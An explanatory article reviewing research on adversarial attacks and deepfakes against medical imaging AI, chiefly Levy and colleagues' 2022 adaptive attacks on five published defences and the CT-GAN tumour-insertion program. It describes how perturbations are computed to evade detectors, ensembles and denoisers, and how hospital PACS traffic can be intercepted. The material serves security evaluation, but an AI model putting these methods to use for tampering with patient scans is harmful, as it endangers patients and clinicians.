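# Levy, Amit, Elovici and Mirsky on the security of deep learning defences for medical imaging

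## Two ways to falsify a scan, and the CT-GAN attack of 2019

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022) is a research paper by Moshe Levy, Guy Amit, Yuval Elovici and Yisroel Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. The researchers attacked five published methods for protecting software that reads medical scans against images altered to mislead it. They concluded that none of the methods is secure against an attacker who plans for the defence, and they advise hospitals to secure their networks and sign their scans instead. A workshop version, *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, followed in November 2024.

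Elovici and Mirsky had worked on falsified scans before. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) described a program that adds fake lung tumours to CT scans or removes real ones. Both papers assume an intruder in the hospital's network and recommend much the same remedy. But the 2022 paper deals with faint noise that people do not notice and that changes only the software's output, whereas CT-GAN changes the anatomy that a doctor sees. Levy and colleagues did not test any defence against fake tumours.

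### The path of a scan through a hospital

A CT scanner combines many X-ray slices of the body into a three-dimensional image. The technician runs it from a workstation, typically a Windows PC, which sends the finished scan over the hospital's network to a central server. The network, the server and the devices attached to them make up the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The server stores the scan in a database, and a radiologist opens it on a viewing workstation in the department, a home computer or sometimes a phone. If the hospital uses a deep learning model, for instance to flag lung nodules, the model processes the same file. The files follow the Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM) standard, which governs their format and exchange. According to DICOM's own overview, the standard dates from 1993 and almost every radiology device implements it.

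An intruder can change a scan at rest, on the server or a radiologist's computer, or in transit, while it crosses the network or sits in a viewing program's memory. An intruder who controls the server can reach every stored scan. One who controls a scanner's workstation can reach the scans from that machine, and one who controls a radiologist's computer can reach the scans that radiologist reads. The intruder has to change the scan before the diagnosis, which may come within minutes of the scan, so Mirsky and colleagues assumed malware that works without a human operator.

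Cawthra, Kuruvilla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, that a PACS cannot operate in isolation. It has to exchange data with scanners, patient registries and other clinical systems, and with specialists who may work outside the hospital. Each connection gives an attacker a possible way in. Some servers are also exposed to the whole internet. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers with Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. HIPAA Journal reports that a team at TrendAI later used Shodan data to count 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries, including 1,189 in the United States. The two teams may not have used the same criteria, so their counts do not give a rate of growth, but many servers were clearly still exposed at the time of the later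 count.

Mirsky and colleagues also carried out a penetration test, an authorised break-in, at one hospital's radiology department. Using a scan of a medical dummy, they showed that they could read and alter scans on their way from a CT scanner to the server. Kim Zetter reported in the Washington Post in April 2019 that the hospital had tried to encrypt this traffic but had configured the encryption wrongly (Ben-Gurion University's copy of her article is titled *Hospital viruses*). The test covered only one hospital, but Fotios Chantzis, a security engineer at the Mayo Clinic who had no part in the study, told Zetter that PACS networks generally run without encryption.

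### How a gradient yields a perturbation

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. It takes the pixel values of an image, x, and returns a prediction. The prediction may be a label, such as "benign" or "malignant", or a map that marks where a tumour lies. Producing such a map is called segmentation. Developers train the network on pairs (x, y), where y is the correct answer for x. A loss function, L(θ, x, y), measures how far the prediction is from y when the parameters have the values θ.

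Training lowers this loss. An algorithm called back-propagation works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to compute the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The training program then moves every parameter a small step against its slope, θ ← θ − η∇θL, where η sets the size of the step. The whole process repeats until the loss stops falling.

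The attacker uses the same procedure but leaves the parameters alone and changes the image. Back-propagation can carry the error one stage further back, to the pixels, and this gives ∇xL, the slope of the loss for each pixel. The attacker now moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, the added noise pattern or perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(∇xL), and the altered image is x′ = x + δ.

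The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so no pixel changes by more than ε. The attacker sets ε low enough for the change to escape notice. The result x′ is called an adversarial sample, and the network it misleads is called the victim model. An attack is untargeted if it aims at any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance.

A deliberately crude model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, shows how changes too small to see can matter. A 512 by 512 slice has 262,144 pixels. If the weights have a typical size of 0.001 and the attacker shifts each pixel by one per cent of the brightness range, always in the direction that raises the sum, the total change is about 2.6. On the logistic curve commonly used to turn such a sum into a probability, that can raise the probability from 21% to 79%. Random noise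 of the same strength would move the sum by only about 0.005, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Real networks are not this simple, but Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that researchers generally trace adversarial samples to the networks' piecewise linear parts, where the same addition takes place.

In an early demonstration on medical images, Finlayson and colleagues built and misled three classifiers, for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Their attack repeats the gradient step many times and, after each step, brings any pixel that has moved too far from its original value back within the permitted range. They also argued that medical models are easy to attack because hospitals take images in standard positions and exposures,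 and because most published models start from the same few network designs. A perturbation therefore need not survive changes of angle or lighting, as it would on a road sign. Levy and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray that a model rated healthy with 99.6% confidence. With the noise added, the model reported pneumonia with 99.9% confidence.

Computing the perturbation requires a gradient, and so some knowledge of the model. Levy and colleagues distinguish two cases. An attacker with full knowledge has the victim model's trained parameters, perhaps extracted from a product that anyone can buy. An attacker with limited knowledge knows only how the developers trained the model, for example on which data, and can use this to train a substitute and compute the perturbation on that. The perturbation often works on the real model too, but this is not guaranteed.

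### Noise and painted anatomy

An adversarial sample misleads only the model. The scan looks unchanged to a radiologist, who may still reach the right diagnosis by reading it independently. The attack is dangerous when people defer to the model or nobody checks its output. A medical deepfake is a scan in which a generative model has added, removed or invented visible anatomy or disease, so it may also mislead the radiologist. Mirsky makes the same distinction in *The Integrity of Medical AI*, a short discussion paper, writing that adversarial samples can cause misdiagnosis, while deepfakes can fool both radiologists and machines. An attacker needs no gradient from the victim model to make a deepfake, because a convincing fake tumour looks real to any competent radiologist or model.

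Both kinds of altered scan still show the patient's own body. Finlayson and colleagues observe that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so a hospital or insurer could catch someone who submits another person's scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier images. An adversarial sample would pass that comparison, and a scan with only a few centimetres of lung changed presumably would too.

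The 2019 and 2022 papers both list insurance fraud, deliberate harm ranging from personal revenge to terrorism, and a ransom scheme in which the attacker alters an unknown number of scans and demands payment to reveal which. Mirsky and colleagues add the sabotage of medical research and a political candidate who withdraws from a race after a false cancer diagnosis. Levy and colleagues add the patient who exaggerates a fracture or a slipped disc to get treatment sooner. Invisible noise suits some of these motives better than others. Their example of fraud is a lesion inserted into a brain MRI as irrefutable evidence of an injury, but a perturbation that people do not notice adds no lesion for a doctor to find. For that fraud to work with an adversarial sample, the insurer would have to accept the model's output as the evidence. Finlayson and colleagues thought it almost inevitable that insurers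 would demand an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses before paying.

### CT-GAN

CT-GAN is named after the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images for the discriminator to classify them as real. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive an additional input. In CT-GAN, this input is the tissue around a hole in the image, and the generator fills the hole to match that tissue, a technique called in-painting.

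The program contains two such GANs, one to add a cancer and one to remove it. They perform the same operation but were trained on different data. Each works on a small cube cut from the scan, 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) along each edge, with an inner cube 16 voxels wide blanked out. Mirsky and colleagues trained the first GAN only on cubes that held nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, so its generator fills the hole with a large nodule. They trained the second on benign specks under 3 millimetres, so its generator fills the hole with tissue that looks healthy.

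The small cube made the task feasible, because a full lung scan can hold more than 157 million voxels and the GANs of the time could handle only about two million pixels. The data came from 888 lung scans in a free public collection. These contained only 169 nodules of the right size for the first network, so the team flipped, shifted and rotated them to produce 11,323 training examples. Each network took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. To alter a scan, the program chooses a location, cuts out the cube, adjusts its scale and contrast, fills the hole, reverses the adjustments and blends the cube back in with noise that matches the rest of the image. To remove nodules, it repeats these steps until none larger than 3 millimetres is left.

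Mirsky and colleagues tested whether a cruder method would have worked as well. They pasted ready-made cut-outs of real nodules into healthy scans, mixed ten of these with ten scans of real cancer, and asked one radiologist to sort them. The radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three real scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong grain.

They then tested CT-GAN itself on three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and on a screening model that had won a million-dollar competition for lung cancer detection in 2017. In the blind trial the radiologists diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing the purpose of the exercise: 30 with nodules added, 30 with every nodule removed, and 20 untouched, half of them with cancer. In the open trial the team explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the tampering in 20 further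 scans, five of each type. The success rates that the paper reports for the attack are these:

| | Blind trial: radiologists | Blind trial: average with the model | Open trial: radiologists | Open trial: average with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules added | 99% | 99.2% | 60% | 70% |
| Nodules removed | 94% | 95.8% | 87% | 90% |

In the blind trial, the figures for added nodules agree with the detailed results, but the figures for removals do not. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and the model did so in all 30. Counted by patient, the three radiologists missed the removed cancer in 28, 27 and 26 of the 30 scans, an average of 90%. The model missed it in 26, or 87%, although the paper's text reports that the attack succeeded against the model every time. The 95.8% average follows from 94.4% for the radiologists and 100% for the model,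 so the error seems to lie in the model's score. Counting by nodule raises the radiologists' figures to between 93 and 97%, but the model's only to 93%. About nine in ten is the safer figure for removals, and it hardly weakens the result. The same readers made almost no mistakes on the untouched scans, so the errors came from the tampering.

The open trial is weaker evidence. Three radiologists each read five scans of each type, so the reported 60% and 87% represent 9 and 13 of 15 readings, and one different answer would change either figure by almost seven points. The warning helped with added nodules, and one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of them. It helped very little with removals. The radiologists were right in two of 30 judgements on places where a nodule had been removed, and they raised five false alarms over unaltered tissue. Mirsky and colleagues suspect that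 a radiologist with this error rate, and the low confidence these three expressed, might choose not to report a suspicion.

They also argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the outcome, since the three agreed closely with one another. This is less than convincing, because agreement among three people with at most seven years in the job does not show how someone with twenty would have read the same scans. The trials also did not follow patients past the first reading. The radiologists recommended follow-up for every patient with added nodules and an immediate biopsy or surgery for about a third. Christian Dameff, an emergency physician and security researcher in San Diego, told Zetter, in the article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, that several steps come between a suspicious scan and an operation, though the patient would still suffer distress and trouble with insurance.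 Those steps do not protect a patient whose tumour has been removed from the scan, because a clean scan gives nobody a reason to look again.

### Whole X-rays from a chatbot

In 2019 a forger had to train a network for the purpose, but for a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) used images from ChatGPT. They showed 17 radiologists from six countries 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, half real and half generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked for a diagnosis and a rating of image quality. The radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. Seven of the 17, or 41%, reported that the set included AI-generated images. The percentage is a share of the radiologists, not of the images, as Blum (2026) makes clear in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*. It may slightly overstate how well they did, because the researchers had asked whether they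 noticed anything unusual.

Once they knew that some images were generated, the radiologists told real from generated with a mean accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator developed at Stanford, their accuracy was 70%. RSNA, which publishes the journal, reports in its press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) that individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58 to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the rest. The generated images tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures.

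Every fake among the 264 X-rays was entirely generated, which limits how far the study's findings apply to tampering. A straight spine or a symmetrical chest is a clue only if those parts were generated, and when an attacker changes a small region of a real scan, the rest of the image is still the patient's own. The nearest comparison is CT-GAN's open trial, in which the radiologists' accuracy was 61% for added nodules and 39% for removed ones, though that trial used CT instead of X-ray and far fewer scans.

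A later experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, comes closer to tampering. They had newer image models from OpenAI and Google generate diseased chest X-rays, either from a written description alone or from the description and a real, normal X-ray. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the first kind as synthetic but only 34.0% of the second, and they wrongly rejected 7.6% of real X-rays. Starting from a real X-ray evidently makes the fake harder to spot, even though these models still redraw the entire picture. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors that follow written instructions can now alter part of an authentic scan, adding or removing lesions with high fidelity. They have assembled a collection of such edits covering 19 diseases and abnormalities.

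## The five defences and how the 2022 paper attacked them

An adaptive attacker designs the perturbation with the defence in mind. Researchers who proposed early defences usually tested them against a less capable attacker, who did not know the model was defended. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten published methods for detecting adversarial samples at three levels of knowledge. The attacker either did not know about the detector, knew its type and how its developers had trained it, or knew its parameters as well. Even against the unaware attacker, six detectors did much worse than their developers had believed. Against the attacker who knew everything, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

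One of the ten methods trains a network to put adversarial samples in an extra class. On images of handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of the samples that Carlini and Wagner had computed against the unprotected network. They then computed samples against the protected network, and every one succeeded, with perturbations only 10% larger on average. The earlier samples were easy to detect because the attack that produced them was not designed to avoid detection.

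Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector by including it in the loss function, so that the same gradient steps would fool both the classifier and the detector. They found that the most obvious way of combining the two goals often made a defence look much stronger than it was. If one part of the loss varies over several orders of magnitude, no fixed weighting can balance it against the rest, and the search for a perturbation stalls.

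Adaptive tests then became common. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading machine learning conferences. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues think that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They describe how they developed each attack, starting with their first hypothesis, to help researchers test their own defences properly. Levy and colleagues cite this work when they recommend that medical researchers attack their own defences and publish the results.

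### Strategies and targets

The five defences in the 2022 paper appeared between 2019 and 2021 at three well-known conferences, CVPR, ISBI and MICCAI. The attacker has either full or limited knowledge of the victim model, and takes the defence into account in both cases.

If a defence is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope to follow, Levy and colleagues include it in the loss function, so that back-propagation also shows which pixel changes would get past it. If the slope is missing or erratic, they substitute a simpler function that behaves similarly and then test the resulting sample on the real defence. They also take many small steps instead of one large one, and start again from a different random perturbation when an attempt fails. If the defence consists of several models, or the attacker does not have the real one, they compute the perturbation on a group of models.

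An attacker's goal depends on the type of defence. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as classifying the input as clean or adversarial, separately from the diagnosis. Robustness methods aim to make the model give the right diagnosis even when the input has been perturbed. An attacker therefore needs only a wrong diagnosis to defeat a robustness method, but to defeat a detector the sample must also pass as clean. Of the five defences, MGM is a detector, GMM combines a detector with adversarial training, and the Ensemble, Denoiser and RBF methods all aim at robustness.

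### Detectors that look for unusual features

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each scan into a list of numbers called features, which the final layer uses to compute the diagnosis. Li and Zhu (2020), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, observed that a perturbation too faint to see in an X-ray grows from layer to layer. By the end of the network, the features of adversarial samples are far from those of clean scans. Medical images are so uniform that the clean features form a fairly compact cluster.

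Their detector, MGM, describes this cloud with a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. For a scan with features z, it computes the log-likelihood

log p(z) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½ log|Σ| − ½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here d is the number of features, 1,024 in their chest X-ray model, and μ is the average of the clean features. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The first two terms are the same for every scan, so only the last one separates clean scans from suspicious ones. It is the squared distance between a scan's features and μ, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction. MGM rejects a scan if the log-likelihood falls below a threshold, which Li and Zhu set so that 95% of the clean training images pass. They fitted the Gaussian to clean scans alone because a detector trained on particular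 attacks may miss new ones.

Li and Zhu reported strong results even in what they called a white-box setting. That term usually means the attacker has full knowledge, but their attacker had full knowledge only of the classifier and tried to fool only the classifier. They found that attacks with many steps were easier to detect than single-step attacks, because each extra step moved the features further from normal. An attacker who knows about MGM has a strong reason to keep the features close to normal.

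Levy and colleagues first put the full log-likelihood into the loss, but this made the computation numerically unstable. They replaced it with the plain squared distance from the centre, ‖z − μ‖², which they write as ‖x − μ‖², using x for the features. A normal scan has a high log-likelihood and a low squared distance, so the attacker lowers the distance while raising the classifier's error.

They do not analyse the instability, but Σ⁻¹ is a likely cause, since it divides each deviation by the variance in that direction. Suppose one feature has a variance of 1, another has a variance of 0.0001, and a sample is off by 0.1 in both. In the log-likelihood, the slope for the second feature is 10,000 times as steep as for the first, so a step small enough not to overshoot on the second hardly moves the first. Carlini and Wagner warned about this kind of imbalance. In the squared distance, both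 slopes are 0.2 and the gradient with respect to the features points straight away from the centre, so the attacker has a steady direction to move against.

A sample found with the simpler function can still pass the original detector because both functions have their best value at the same point, z = μ. A sample close to μ in plain distance can still be far from it relative to the spread, but Li and Zhu had added a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which limits how far the two measures can diverge. The sample also only has to score as well as the least typical clean image that passes the threshold, so it doesn't have to reach μ.

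A detector that inspected more layers might not work much better. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) describes an addition to existing attacks that models the clean features of every layer to hide the adversarial features among them. An older technique copies the features of one chosen clean image, which is hard to do in all layers at once with medical scans because their backgrounds and lesions differ.

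GMM, short for Gaussian mixture model, comes from *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (Li, Pan and Zhu, 2020, later published at ISBI 2021). It extends this design by fitting a separate distribution to the clean features of each diagnosis. A scan labelled as diabetic swelling of the retina, for example, should have features typical of that condition, not just of clean scans in general. Levy and colleagues describe the method as using one Gaussian per class, though the original allows several. GMM also adds adversarial training of the classifier, to handle samples too close to clean scans for the detector to notice.

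In the notation of the previous section, with E for the average over the training images, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

The inner search finds the perturbation that most damages the current model, and the outer search adjusts the model's parameters to withstand it. Labelled medical images are scarce, so Li and colleagues trained on 4,000 labelled retinal scans and 1,000 unlabelled ones, using the model's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled scans. They used only the one-step fast gradient sign method for the inner search. Tramèr and colleagues caution that a model trained on an attack that does not reliably find adversarial samples will not resist a stronger attack. Li and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. When they doubled the permitted perturbation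 in a many-step attack, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 17.5%, which left most of the protection to the detector. But these tests, too, attacked only the classifier.

The method that had worked on MGM did not work on GMM, which Levy and colleagues attribute to the adversarial training. They divided the attack into two stages. The first lowers the classifier's confidence in the true diagnosis to find the nearest wrong one. The second raises both the classifier's confidence in that diagnosis and the detector's score for it. The attacker has to choose a class because the separate distributions have no common centre to aim for, and a distant class might need a larger perturbation than the limit allows. The features typical of a diagnosis are mostly the ones that lead the classifier to make it, so moving towards them satisfies both parts of the defence.

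### Averaging several networks

The Ensemble method relies on several networks being harder to mislead than one. Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, trained three networks to judge whether lung nodules were malignant. They gave each network different initial parameters and included adversarial samples in the training set. In the patent that followed, *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems* (2023), Paul, Goldgof and colleagues describe how the system combines the networks' probabilities into one and uses it to assign the label.

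The defence appeared to work very well. Without it, the fast gradient sign method reduced the three networks' accuracy from about 75% to between 39 and 46%. With the defence, Paul and colleagues measured 82% accuracy under the same attack, higher than any single network's accuracy on clean images. They also tested an attack that alters a single pixel, which reduced accuracy only slightly even without the defence.

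An attacker might be expected to need one perturbation worked out jointly for all the networks. Levy and colleagues found that separate ones would do. They computed a one-step perturbation for each network and added the average to the scan:

x′ = x + ε · (1/N) · [sign(∇xL₁) + … + sign(∇xL_N)],

where N is the number of networks and L₁ to L_N are their losses. Suppose that, at one pixel, two of three networks have a positive gradient and the third a negative one. The signs are +1, +1 and −1, which average to 1/3, so the pixel becomes brighter by ε/3. This helps to mislead the first two networks and slightly helps the third to get the answer right. Where all three signs agree, the pixel moves by the full ε, and no pixel ever moves further than that.

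The average still works against each network because it contains that network's own perturbation at a third of its strength. Even if the three gradients were unrelated, the contributions from the other two would act like random noise and mostly cancel over a large image. In the crude pixel-adding model of the previous section, a change of one per cent per pixel would still shift the sum by about 0.87. A third of the effect may not be enough to change the diagnosis, but the networks have a good deal in common. If the gradients of any two networks have the same sign at 80% of pixels, and the slopes are of similar size, the average has about 73% of the effect on each network that a perturbation made for that network alone would have.

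Such agreement is likely among networks that differ mainly in their starting values. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial samples often carry over even between models trained in completely different ways on different data. Averaging the diagnoses then adds little protection, because the networks tend to make the same mistake. The attack uses the same fast gradient sign method that Paul and colleagues had tested, but adapts it by taking a gradient from every network in the group.

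### A denoiser trained on random noise

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If it is trained to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, it can serve as a filter in front of a classifier. But reconstruction can blur fine detail or introduce errors, which the classifier may then amplify. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Medical Image Diagnosis with Denoising Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided this by building the autoencoder into the classifier. The two share their early layers, which learn to compress an image in a way that suppresses noise, and the classifier still receives the original scan. After training, the classifier does not need the part that reconstructs the image.

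The training loss has three parts. One penalises wrong diagnoses, another poor reconstructions, and the third, which Xue and colleagues call the neighbour loss, penalises any difference between the features of a clean image and those of a noisy copy. They made the copies by adding uniform random noise to each pixel. They couldn't train on every possible noisy version of an image, so they hoped that a random sample would teach the network to treat nearby adversarial samples the same way as the clean image.

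In the pixel-adding model, an adversarial perturbation has about 500 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. Copies with random noise will almost never contain a disturbance like that, so the network mostly learns to withstand noise that would hardly have affected it anyway. Its features may become more stable in general, as the improved results of Xue and colleagues suggest, but an attacker can still use a new gradient to find directions in which they are unstable.

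Xue and colleagues say they mainly tested attacks by someone who can see the network's output but not its parameters, which they considered the more realistic case. Levy and colleagues kept to that limit. They trained several substitute models, each with the denoiser built in, computed averaged perturbations on them as they had for the Ensemble method, and tried the most effective samples on the real model. Their attacker did need to know the design of the defence, which goes beyond the paper's general definition of limited knowledge. This is closer to Carlini and Wagner's middle level, where the attacker knows the type of defence and its training but not the parameters.

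### Layers that respond only near a centre

The RBF method changes the network's basic arithmetic. Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They add units based on a radial basis function, whose output depends on the distance from a central point:

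φ = exp(−β · D(f, c)).

Here f is the list of features at one position in the image, c is the centre, D is a squared distance and β sets how quickly the output falls with distance. The output is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far from it, where a small change to the features makes almost no difference. The network learns the centres, the widths and the distance measure along with its other parameters. This is meant to draw images of the same class together and push different classes apart, so that a small perturbation no longer moves a scan across the boundary between classes.

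The flat parts of this curve also make attacks harder. If β · D is 10, the exponential factor shrinks the slope to about 0.00005 of what it would otherwise be, though the slope still has a direction. The gradient can also reach the pixels without going through an exponential, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues place the outputs of the new units beside the ordinary features instead of replacing them, and the ordinary features still pass to the next layer. Levy and colleagues instead describe the function as acting on features that have already been joined together.

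Levy and colleagues could use the original loss here. They used many iterations with small steps, ran several attack algorithms on each image and kept the best result. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a similar approach for any loss that is hard to optimise.

The claim in the 2022 abstract that none of the earlier works considered an informed attacker is too strong for RBF. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran attacks with full knowledge, and because the RBF units are part of the network, its gradient already includes the defence. They also checked for gradient masking, where a defence only hides the gradient and so looks safer than it is. Two signs of masking are that attacks in many steps do no better than a single step, and that attacks made on a different model do better than attacks on the real one. They found neither, and their model also held up fairly well against attacks that use no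 gradient at all. But they ran their attacks for too few iterations, stopping after five on chest X-rays and after at most 30 on skin images.

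## What the tests found and how much they prove

Levy and colleagues tested the five defences on six public collections of images: two of chest X-rays and one each of lung CT slices, brain MRI scans, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The largest holds more than 100,000 chest X-rays from 30,000 patients, and the smallest holds MRI scans from 110 patients. The team rebuilt each defence, scored it on clean images and repeated the attack its developers had used. The scores were similar to the published ones, and the team took this as a sign that they had rebuilt the defences correctly. They then ran their own attack, with the same limit on how much any pixel could change.

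| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | New attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM | Retina | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
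| RBF (segmentation) | Brain MRI | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF (segmentation) | Skin | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

The first six rows give accuracy as a percentage. For MGM and GMM, an altered scan that the detector flags evidently counts as a success for the defence. The last two rows give the Dice score, here out of 100. It measures how well the predicted outline P of a lesion overlaps the true outline T: 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|).

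Three defences scored near 0 under attack. When a model chooses between two labels, as with the lung nodules, guessing scores about 50%, so a score near 0 means the attacker can reverse almost every answer. RBF and GMM kept between 14 and 23 points, which Levy and colleagues attribute to gradients that are harder to compute.

Levy and colleagues also scored MGM with its developers' measure, the AUROC. For a detector, this is the probability that it rates a random adversarial sample as more suspicious than a random clean scan. The AUROC fell from 96.9% under the original attack to 0, so every adversarial sample looked more normal to MGM than every clean scan did. The attack pulls a scan's features towards the centre of the clean ones, and nothing makes it stop at a typical distance. A defender could start rejecting scans that lie too close to the centre, but an attacker who knew this could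 stop sooner. For GMM, the developers' measure gives no further information, because Levy and colleagues calculated GMM's accuracy by subtracting that measure from 100.

### The averages

Levy and colleagues write that their attacks reduce a defended model's accuracy by 50% on average for classification and 30% for segmentation. The classification figure is the difference between accuracy under the original attack and accuracy under the new one, which averages 49.7 percentage points over the six classification rows. Compared with accuracy on clean images, the average loss is 77.5 points.

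The segmentation figure does not match the table. The two Dice scores fall by 21.3 and 61.2 points from the original attack to the new one, an average of about 41. Compared with clean images, they fall by about 60 points. Elsewhere the paper gives 30% as the average drop for RBF and GMM, which matches their three classification rows (30.4 points), so the segmentation figure may be a slip. Both published averages understate the damage from the attacks.

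### A broken defence or a stronger attack

Measuring what a defence contributes requires four scores, with and without the defence under both the old attack and the new one. Levy and colleagues report three, omitting the undefended model's score under the new attack. This does not matter for MGM, Ensemble and GMM, because the original attack already reduced their undefended models' scores to 0. GMM's remaining 19.4 and 14.1 points therefore show real but slight protection, and the abstract exaggerates a little when it describes the defences as useless.

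The undefended model's missing score matters most for RBF, because the new attack uses many steps and several algorithms and would be stronger against any model. Under this attack, the defended model scored 22.9% on chest X-rays. If the undefended model would have scored zero, the RBF layers were still protecting almost a quarter of the scans, but if it would also have scored 22.9%, they gave no protection. The test therefore does not show how much of the damage came from getting round the defence, though no hospital could rely on the model in either case.

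Two of the three RBF rows are odd in other ways. On chest X-rays, the defended model did worse under the original attack than the undefended one. Levy and colleagues suspect this was due to the way the layer was connected for classification, and say they wrote to the developers several times without an answer. On skin images, the defended model scored higher under the original attack than on clean images, which they do not explain. Only the brain MRI scores are as expected, with the defence helping against the original attack and failing against the new one.

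Levy and colleagues also had to change the design of two defences. The Ensemble's original networks did poorly on the available CT images even without an attack. The RBF model did poorly on clean images, and the team had no code from its developers to check against. They substituted two standard networks of similar size, ResNet20 and ResNet34. They defend the substitution on the grounds that the rebuilt defences performed much as published under the original attacks. This is fairly convincing for the Ensemble, because it scored 80.4%, close to the 82% that Paul and colleagues measured on their private data, and because the averaging attack does not depend on a particular network design. It is less convincing for RBF, given the chest X-ray result.

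Only the Denoiser was tested against an attacker with limited knowledge, and its score of 3% is surprisingly low. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best attacks computed on a substitute model typically succeed less than half the time, because two networks with the same design can still differ a great deal internally. Levy and colleagues used several substitutes, which should have helped the attacker, but they also selected "the most effective adversarial samples" before trying them on the real model. Their description doesn't make clear whether they chose the best version of each scan, in which case 3% describes the whole test set, or kept only the scans on which the attack worked best, in which case it exaggerates the attacker's success.

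Levy and colleagues do not report the number of images behind each score, the variation between runs or numerical values for the pixel limits. Chance is unlikely to explain falls of 80 points or more, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

### From five defences to all defences

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a defence is secure. Levy and colleagues go further and conclude that all state-of-the-art defences in medical imaging provide no security, but five examples cannot establish that. Earlier work by Carlini and Wagner and by Tramèr and colleagues makes it reasonable to distrust any defence that has not faced an adaptive attacker, though it cannot show how the next defence tested will perform.

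Adversarial training is the main counterexample. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from the work that Levy and colleagues followed when they combined several algorithms against RBF. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range. Balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, fell to 0% for ordinary models on all five collections of images. Adversarially trained models kept between 57 and 74%, a loss of 6 to 19 points from their scores on unaltered images. As with RBF, the model's gradient already includes the defence.

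The protection is only partial. On the breast images, where the model chooses between two labels, it scored 64.8% under attack, not far above guessing, and only 74.8% on clean images. Adversarial training discourages a model from using patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, but many of those patterns are useful for diagnosis, as the paper's title indicates.

Levy and colleagues point out that adversarial training did not protect the Ensemble, so the method does not guarantee protection. Dong and colleagues consider adversarial training the most effective approach. They built a common benchmark for it because published defences had been tested in such different ways that their results were hard to compare.

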